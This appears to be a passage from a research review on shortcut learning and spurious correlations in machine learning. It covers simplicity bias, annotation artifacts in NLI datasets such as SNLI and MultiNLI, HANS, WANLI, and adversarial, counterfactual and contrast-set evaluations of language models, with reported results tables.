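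In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the complicated features predicted it perfectly. Networks reached 100% accuracy on new data when trained without the simple feature, but when trained with it they reached only about 95% and did not use the complicated features. The log-odds argument cannot explain this result, because the networks ignored a better feature and lost accuracy even on the training distribution. They also fitted 98% to almost 100% of the training examples, so they must have memorised many of those whose label the simple feature could not determine.

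These datasets are artificial, so applying their results to real photographs depends on the hypothesis that spurious features tend to be simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work used partly synthetic data because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature, and they give a rigorous one for networks with a single hidden layer. Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because in Nagarajan and colleagues' tasks the core feature also needs only a straight boundary. Simplicity bias can also do harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that it can lower accuracy for some groups in balanced data if those groups are more complex for the model than others.

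### When and where shortcuts form

Networks seem to learn the shortcut first and the exceptions later. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds early, the network's accuracy was 93.8% on average but only 6.7% in the worst group, as one would expect if it was mostly classifying backgrounds. Full training raised the worst group's accuracy to 60.0% on new images and 100% on the training images, which suggests that the network partly memorised the exceptions.

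Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer a mathematical account of why networks learn some patterns before others. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a training step on one input changes a network's output on others. For an extremely wide network, the NTK stays fixed during training, and the output splits into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions. With a squared-error loss, the error in each pattern after time t is proportional to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, then by the time its error has fallen to 1% of its initial value, the other's is still at 63%.

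Lim and colleagues show that, for linear networks and clustered data, patterns associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues and keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles and one unit from the origin, the weight of a cluster with share π of the data is π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the average variance within clusters. If each usual combination of bird and background makes up 47.5% of the data and each unusual one makes up 2.5%, a variance of 0.5 gives weights of 0.49 and 0.05. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.96. The imbalance therefore depends on examples varying within each group, as real photographs do.

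The same paper argues that the tendency toward a large margin is not the only cause of shortcuts. A linear network trained with a penalty that keeps its outputs small still learns a boundary that favours the larger clusters, however strong the penalty is.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Lim and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained it on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair. They measured how closely different labellings of the images matched the patterns with large eigenvalues, and found that "shortcut labels" matched better than the true labels. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by hand after inspecting the network's predictions. The result therefore shows that the network had learned something that was easy to learn by this measure, but it doesn't show that the measure could have identified the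 shortcut in advance.

Tsoy and Konstantinov asked where in a network the shortcut forms. They divided each of four network designs into six blocks and trained some blocks on skewed images, which contained the spurious clue, and the others on clean images. On Waterbirds, almost all the extra error disappeared when only the last layer of a ResNet-18 learned from skewed images, and about a third of it remained when only the last layer learned from clean images. The earlier blocks had evidently kept much of the information about the birds, but the final layer of a network trained only on skewed images used it poorly.

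Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that earlier blocks mainly encode the spurious feature and later ones mainly lose the core feature. No single block accounted for the whole effect, and the blocks that contributed most varied with the spurious feature. For a small vision transformer (another type of image network) and a watermark in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, letting the second and third blocks learn from clean data removed about 80% of the extra error. When the spurious feature was a person's gender in CelebA, the fifth block accounted for the largest share of the effect, 59%. A remedy aimed at one fixed layer is therefore unlikely to work for every spurious feature.

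### What counts as spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other, for example because a third thing causes both. Machine learning researchers rarely use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 4%. In 44% of the papers, a correlation was considered spurious if it did not hold on new data, in 36% if it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% if it was harmful, and in 18% if a person would not use it. Some papers used more than one of these meanings.

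A correlation can be spurious in the causal sense without being spurious in the sense of failing on new data. For example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness can help predict the tidal range. Making the night brighter would not change the tides, but the correlation is stable from one month to the next, so a model that used it might predict reasonably well.

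In the more troubling case of toxic comments, Bell and Wang describe the link between mentions of minority groups and abuse as real and stable, because these groups receive so much abuse online. A classifier that uses this link will wrongly flag harmless comments about them, so the link is spurious if "spurious" means harmful, but not if it means unstable. In medical images, a sign of disease that no radiologist has noticed would be spurious if models should reason as people do, yet finding such signs is one reason to build the model.

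Even the background in Waterbirds is spurious only because of how researchers defined the task. Outside the dataset, ducks are more common on lakes than in forests, and a birdwatcher would reasonably use that to identify them. Sagawa and colleagues treated the background as irrelevant and measured accuracy on birds pictured outside their usual habitat.

Stability is the easiest of these meanings to test, but only if researchers specify the distributions in which the correlation has to hold. Bell and Wang found that they rarely do, and no correlation holds in every possible distribution. The choice of distributions affects whether a developer should remove a spurious feature. In the two-feature example, removing it gains 75 points if the shift happens and loses 10 if it does not.

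## Which spurious patterns have been found in language datasets?

Many of the known spurious features in language datasets are annotation artifacts, which are patterns left by habits that most of the people writing the examples share. Researchers have studied these most in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails or contradicts another (the hypothesis).

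### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has over 550,000 sentence pairs, and MultiNLI (MNLI) has over 425,000. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely not true (contradiction). SNLI's premises were captions of Flickr photos, while MultiNLI's came from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

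Someone who has to write many such sentences quickly will reuse a few methods. One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." To write an entailed sentence, the worker made the premise vaguer, saying that there are at least three people on a loading dock. To write a neutral one, the worker added a purpose, saying that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family. To write a contradiction, the worker used "not", saying that she is not taking money for any of her sticks.

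In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found the same word patterns throughout both datasets. Entailed hypotheses tended to contain general words, such as "animal" for a dog or "instrument" for a guitar. Neutral ones tended to contain reasons, adjectives like "sad" and superlatives like "favorite". Contradictions tended to contain "nobody", "never", "nothing" and "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

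The instructions may have taught workers some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines gave an example premise about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence and one about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

The length of a hypothesis was also a clue to its label in SNLI. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

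### Classifiers that get only the hypothesis

A hypothesis alone should not reveal whether it follows from a premise. Gururangan and colleagues tested this with fastText, a simple program that classifies text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network. Both teams trained and tested their classifiers on hypotheses without the premises, then compared their accuracy with that of always choosing the most common label.

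| Dataset | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

A classifier could therefore label about two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI correctly without seeing the premise. The last row also shows that these clues persist across genres, so testing on new kinds of text would not expose them if workers wrote the new hypotheses under the same instructions.

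Poliak and colleagues tested eight other NLI datasets, and on four of them their hypothesis-only network did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gain was on SPR, where it scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for that baseline and 80.6% for the best published system. A program, not crowd workers, produced SPR's hypotheses from templates. One example is "The judge was aware of the dismissing." A classifier might label this correctly because it has learned that judges usually know what they are doing, which is knowledge about the world rather than a quirk of the dataset. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language. Researchers therefore need to examine the hypotheses before attributing a high hypothesis-only score to the people who wrote them.

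### Easy and hard subsets

To find out how much ordinary NLI models depended on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into an easy subset, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard subset containing the rest. They then trained three of the best models of the time on complete sentence pairs.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
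|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

(The MultiNLI columns are for the same kinds of text as in training.)

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gaps of 20 to 30 points between the easy and hard subsets are consistent with this but don't prove it. A model that copied fastText's answers would score 100% on the easy subset and 0% on the hard one. DIIN got 72.7% of the hard SNLI examples right, so it must have been using the premise a good deal.

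The hard subset may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts, such as label errors. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong, and that fastText's predictions match 70% of the correct labels and 15% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is then about 67%, as on SNLI. Wrong labels make up 13% of the hard subset and only 1% of the easy one, so a classifier that always gave the correct label would score 87% on the hard subset and 99% on the easy one. The true rate of label errors may be quite different, but they could account for some of the gap.

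The hypothesis-only result shows that the dataset contains these clues, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on both sentences uses them. The experiments on simplicity bias give a reason to suspect that it will. Testing this requires a challenge set in which the clue points to the wrong answer.

Some spurious patterns appear only when the premise and hypothesis are compared, so a low hypothesis-only score does not show that a dataset is free of them. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Complete overlap is therefore a strong sign of entailment, but a classifier that sees only the hypothesis cannot detect it.

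### HANS and word overlap

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set that tests whether natural language inference models follow three heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. Each heuristic is a special case of the one before.

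All three work well on MultiNLI's training data, where far more examples support them than contradict them:

| Heuristic | A pair on which it fails | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

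A model may not learn much about word order even from the 261 contradicting examples. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could get these right by keeping the first shortcut and adding a second one about negation.

HANS has 30,000 examples, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates. The heuristic gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues chose words that made every sentence plausible, and used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set. They counted "neutral" and "contradiction" as the same answer, "not entailed", so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

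They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The best was BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. Its accuracy on HANS was:

| Heuristic | Correct answer is "entailed" | Correct answer is "not entailed" |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The average of the six figures is about 55%, which looks like guessing. But a model that was merely confused by the sentences would be right about half the time in both columns. BERT nearly always answered "entailed", as it would if it followed the heuristics. It was wrong every time the subject and object changed places, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". (Later work found that scores on HANS vary considerably between training runs of the same model, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.)

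HANS is less informative about which of the three heuristics a model uses. All its hypotheses consist of words from the premise, so lexical overlap alone could produce the whole pattern. It must have done so for one of the other models, which had no information about word order.

People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they make different mistakes from BERT. Crowd workers averaged 76%, and they did about equally well when the answer was "entailed" (75%) and when it was not (77%). McCoy and colleagues had discarded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions, so the 76% comes from fairly careful people. Three linguists averaged 97%, so it is unlikely that BERT failed because the sentences were ambiguous or the labels wrong.

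### Adding HANS-like examples to training

McCoy and colleagues next tested whether the models or the training data were at fault. They added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to MultiNLI, which made the training set about 8% larger. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed about the same (84.4%, compared with 84.1% before). BERT could therefore learn the distinctions, but MultiNLI had provided too little training signal for it to do so.

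BERT could have achieved that result by memorising the 30 templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, each time leaving six templates out of training and testing on those six. BERT generalised to some of the templates it had not seen. Its accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose from 0% to 100%, although it had trained on no such pairs. Its accuracy on sentences like "Probably the artists saw the authors", which does not entail that the artists saw the authors, rose from 8% to 84%.

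The extra training sometimes backfired. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", and BERT originally classified all such passive examples correctly. When the added data contained only passive sentences whose hypotheses did not follow, its accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

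McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on an existing set of sentence pairs about whether one animal is nastier than another. On pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, adding the full set of examples to the training data raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Adding counterexamples helps with the cases they cover, but the benefit for other cases is hard to predict.

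### Should any single word predict the label?

HANS tests patterns that researchers already suspected. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a way to search for unsuspected ones. It is based on the strong claim that tests of language understanding should be competency problems, which they define as problems where no single feature carries information about the label. With three labels, for example, each should have a probability of one third given any one word. Their reason is that context can reverse the effect of any word. "Amazing" usually occurs in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because the review might say "not amazing" or be sarcastic.

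Even a mild bias in the writers breaks the condition. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and that people discard a share r of their ideas for examples in which a certain word goes with the negative label. Among the examples they keep, the probability of the positive label given that word is

$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{word})=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If they discard one such idea in five, the figure rises from 50% to 55.6%. Collecting more data the same way doesn't change the figure, but it makes the bias easier for a model to detect.

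To find such words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here n is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information. If a word occurs in 900 examples of a dataset with three balanced labels, and 45% of those examples are contradictions, the standard error is √(0.222/900) ≈ 0.0157, so z = (0.45 − 0.333)/0.0157 ≈ 7.4. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so some will have a high z by chance. Gardner and colleagues allow for this by dividing their 1% significance level by 28,000, which puts the threshold at about 5. This word's z is well above that. If the word had occurred in only 90 examples, z would be 2.3 and the same 45% could easily be chance.

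They found many more suspicious words in SNLI than earlier studies had, including "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" and "near" for entailment. But a word can have a high z-statistic and still be a weak clue to the label. A word that occurs 90,000 times would cross the threshold if 34.1% of its occurrences had the same label, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance, and a classifier would gain almost nothing from using that word.

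To test whether models use the weaker clues, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's confidence in the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that nobody writes one-word sentence pairs and that the model might treat the same words differently in context.

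### Legitimate correlations

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues that correlations between words and labels arise even without any bias in the writers. In reviews of the form "the pizza was amazing", "pizza" will predict a positive label if the reviewers happen to like pizza. Relying on this correlation is risky because other reviewers may dislike pizza, and replacing "pizza" with "movie" would not change the sentiment. "Amazing" predicts the label because it contributes to the sentiment, and that correlation would fail only if the word changed its meaning or people started negating it much more often.

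In Eisenstein's example, half of all reviews would have to use negation for no word to predict the label. Reviewers would have to write that the pizza wasn't disappointing as often as they wrote that it was delicious. If they use negation only 10% of the time, 90% of positive reviews contain a positive adjective, compared with 10% of negative ones, without anything one could reasonably call bias. Eisenstein concludes that researchers need knowledge of the subject, not just correlations, to tell which clues threaten a model. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that, in language tasks, correlated words are more often ones the label really depends on.

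The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting reviews, and object to it only as a test of whether a machine understands language. Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for a developer who wants a classifier that works on new data. By that standard, the link between negation and contradiction is a bad clue because it holds in crowdsourced training data but not in text people produce under more natural conditions, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021).

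Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing a dataset can remove all such clues. Their example is a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. But a model could memorise the word pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would require examples in which "very good" is negative, and a model could then learn nothing from the pairs. Balancing longer and longer phrases, up to the length of the longest text, would leave nothing in the dataset that predicts the label.

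This shows that complete balance is useless, but partial balance may still help. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that removing some correlations can improve accuracy on new data, and leave open whether there is a good intermediate level of balance. They also argue that complete balance would be undesirable even if it were possible, because some correlations are reasonable defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader with no other information should assume they are. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they would rather models didn't use as defaults.

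### Filtered and machine-written datasets

In adversarial filtering, dataset builders train a model on their examples and remove the ones it solves easily, on the theory that easy examples contain artifacts. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race. Models scored 47% on HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, when it was released, and later models reached 93%. On WinoGrande, another such test, scores rose from 79% to 90%. Gains like these usually came within a year or two. Schwartz and Stanovsky believe the larger models found subtler clues, but the scores alone can't rule out that the models had become better at the task.

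Filtering can also create artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a clue that the answer is not "contradiction". Filtering out easy examples can also remove true information, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) added new examples instead of only deleting old ones. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on MultiNLI and picked out the pairs for which its confidence in the correct answer fluctuated most during training. Gardner and colleagues had found far fewer suspicious words among such pairs in SNLI than in a random sample of the same size. For each pair picked from MultiNLI, Liu and colleagues found four similar ones with the same label and had the language model GPT-3 write more pairs like these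 five. They kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's answers had varied most between stages of its training. Two crowd workers then labelled each pair, and could correct or discard it. This left 107,885 pairs, and the workers had revised only 3.5% of them.

RoBERTa did better on all eight outside test sets when Liu and colleagues trained it on WANLI instead of MultiNLI, which is about four times as large:

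| Test set | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on both | Trained on WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 78.1% | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Adversarial NLI | 32.4% | 36.8% | 41.1% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 52.7% | 68.4% | 81.4% |
| Varied linguistic phenomena (Diagnostics) | 68.5% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Fact checking (FEVER-NLI) | 68.3% | 70.8% | 70.1% |

Adding MultiNLI to WANLI made the results worse on four of these five sets. Liu and colleagues used RoBERTa both to select the examples and to measure the benefit, so a different model might gain less. They also did not test which steps of the procedure mattered, because of the cost of collecting more datasets.

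WANLI has weaker artifacts than MultiNLI, but it still has some. With balanced labels and equal amounts of data, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI. Guessing would score 33.3% on either, so the classifier's advantage over guessing was about half as large on WANLI. However, a classifier given only the premise scored 42.9% on WANLI. The premise alone can't reveal the label in MultiNLI, because workers wrote a hypothesis for each label for every premise.

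"Not" and "no" still predicted the label in WANLI, but most of the other predictive words were different from those in MultiNLI, and some, such as "second" and "was", had no obvious connection to any label. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of the new clues came from GPT-3, whose prompts differed slightly for each label. A list of clue words from MultiNLI is therefore a poor check on a machine-written dataset, and WANLI's list may be no better for data from a model other than GPT-3. More human editing would not have prevented the problem, because in pilot studies, workers with more freedom to revise the sentences often reintroduced the old artifacts.

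## What happens when language test examples are edited or written to fool a model?

The sentences in HANS came from templates. Researchers can also edit an existing test example, so that a wrong answer points to the change, or write new examples while watching which ones a model gets wrong. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, call data adversarial if it was designed to lower the scores of some class of models without lowering people's scores. The condition about people excludes tests that are wrongly labelled or harder for people too.

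### Distracting sentences

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph rather than a label from a fixed list, but developers train and test a model on SQuAD much as they would a classifier. The F1 score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

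Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but left the correct answer unchanged. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", then added the fake answer "Central Park" to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar, which gave up to five versions, and other workers removed any that were ungrammatical or contradicted the correct answer. The program then tried the remaining versions on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

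Sixteen published models averaged 75.4 on the original paragraphs and 36.4 on the altered ones. In the four models the researchers studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors came from the added sentence.

People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that was due to keeping the worst of several answers. If readers make a careless mistake on 10% of questions, whatever the paragraph says, the worst of five readers' answers to a question will be wrong 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). To avoid this effect, Jia and Liang also tested one version chosen at random. People then scored 89.2, and the sixteen models averaged 46.6, so the models still lost about 29 of the 39 points they had lost when only the worst answer counted.

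Jia and Liang also trained one of the models on paragraphs with added sentences. Its score on the altered test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the same model scored 39.2, only slightly above the 34.3 it scored without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar fake answers.

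### Edits that change the correct answer

A distracting sentence leaves the correct answer alone. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to do the opposite, turning negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative without unnecessary changes. One worker changed a film's "worst ever" scene to its "wildest ever" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers trained models on 1,707 original reviews, on the revised versions, or on both, and tested them on 488 other reviews and their revisions. The table gives accuracy for a linear classifier that weighs individual words, a neural network without pretraining (a Bi-LSTM), and BERT:

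| Training reviews | Words: original | Words: revised | Bi-LSTM: original | Bi-LSTM: revised | BERT: original | BERT: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (about 3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
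| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 88.7% | 79.5% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The word classifier does badly in both directions because editors leave words like "horror" and "romantic" in place, and the revision reverses the correlation between every such word and the label. "Horror", for example, is more common in negative reviews before revision and in positive ones after. In the combined data it occurs about equally often with both labels, so it no longer helps predict the label. The revised test set is a good test for reliance on such words, but it is a harsher shift than a new group of reviewers would normally cause.

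BERT lost only about 5 points on the revised reviews. Some of that could be due to style, since BERT could learn to tell revised reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy. Training on both kinds of review also helped on text from other sources, namely Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of model on these, and the models did better in 14 of 15 comparisons when trained on both kinds of review than when trained on the same number of original reviews.

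For natural language inference, workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs to fit each of the other two labels. BERT's accuracy was as follows:

| Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 3,300 with revised premises | 50.6% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| 3,300 with revised hypotheses | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
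| Both kinds of revision (6,600) | 64.7% | 64.6% | 67.8% |
| Original and both revisions (8,300) | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Revised premises are the harder test because the hypothesis keeps the words that hint at the original label, while the correct label changes. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis does well on ordinary SNLI pairs but scored only 15.4% on pairs with revised premises, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Adding 6,600 revised pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on revised premises from 39.7% to 64.6%, whereas training on 300 times as much ordinary data raised it only to 54.3%.

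### Contrast sets and consistency

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that a dataset's own creators make such edits, because they know best what the dataset should test. A contrast set is a group of slightly edited versions of one test example, most of them with a different correct answer. The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, usually at one to three minutes per example. Six of the results were:

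| Task | Original test | Contrast examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Does a statement support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Sentences about two pictures (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Who or what a passage refers to (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| Which word a phrase belongs to (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

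(The figures are percentages, except for Quoref's first two, which are F1 scores.)

Consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original. It falls as sets grow, even if accuracy stays the same. A model that is right on 90% of examples, with independent errors, will get every example right in only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of sets of four. Low consistency is therefore informative only when compared with the consistency expected from the model's accuracy if its errors were independent.

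For film reviews, with one edited version per original, independent errors would give a consistency of 0.938 × 0.842 = 79.0%. The actual figure was 77.8%, so consistency adds almost nothing to the two accuracies. For the last task in the table, independent errors would give 29.8%, but the actual figure was 17.3%. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency", the phrase belongs to "demanded". A model that always connected "with" to the same word would get one version right and the other wrong, so its consistency would be zero. The two accuracies in the table allow a consistency as low as 10.7%, and the tested model came close to that minimum, which showed a fixed preference that the accuracies alone could not have shown.

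Members of the research team who had not written the edits also answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions for each of four datasets. Their scores fell 0.4 points on the edited film reviews, where the model's fell 9.6, and 6.8 points on Quoref, where the model's fell 15.1. Harder questions might therefore explain nearly half of the model's drop on Quoref. Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that a model has learned the task, because nobody can write every possible edit.

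### Templates and stress tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method and software tool that borrows from software testing. The tester lists abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, and writes three kinds of test for them. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers, often built from templates. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

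The researchers tested three companies' commercial sentiment classifiers in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is positive or neutral | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
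| "This aircraft is not private" is neutral | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| A new place name leaves the answer unchanged | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| An added insult does not raise the score | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

(Each quotation stands for a whole family of similar sentences.)

BERT and RoBERTa failed almost every neutral sentence, but their training data had only positive and negative labels, so these failures are weak evidence of whether they understand "not". They correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9%, respectively, of the ordinary film-review sentences that contained a negation. The failure rate on a template therefore doesn't estimate how often a model will fail in use, which depends on how often people write sentences like those the template generates.

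The tests are more useful for finding faults. In one experiment, 18 language researchers and developers each had two hours to test a BERT model that identifies duplicate questions. Those working unaided found 2.2 serious faults on average, while those given CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found 6.2. A Microsoft team, whose product had already been through many rounds of testing, found many new faults in a session of about five hours.

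In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted the errors of the best sentence-encoding model on MultiNLI into types, then wrote programs to produce many more test examples of six types. Some programs added an irrelevant true statement, as in "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true", which should not affect the label. The model scored 74.2% on MultiNLI, 47.2% when the hypothesis ended in "and true is true", and 39.5% when it ended in "and false is not true".

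Another program replaced a word with its opposite and labelled the result a contradiction. The model scored only 15.1% on these examples. The label isn't always correct, because opposites don't contradict each other in every context. But at least two of three annotators agreed with it for 86% of a sample, so wrong labels can explain only a small part of the failure.

Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, found the stress tests less revealing than HANS. On average, the older model ESIM scored 8.4 points lower on the stress tests than on MultiNLI, and a large version of BERT scored 8.6 points lower, but the two models differed greatly on HANS.

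### Examples selected because a model fails on them

Naik and colleagues drew the ideas for their stress tests from one model's mistakes. Of the six models they compared, that model had the best MultiNLI score but the worst score on four of the six stress tests. Choosing the types of test based on its mistakes may have put it at a disadvantage. This problem is more serious when researchers select individual examples that a model gets wrong.

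Some programs edit test examples automatically, replacing words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. The new answer is an error only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two such programs in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* and found that the replacements often changed the meaning, and that 38% introduced grammatical errors.

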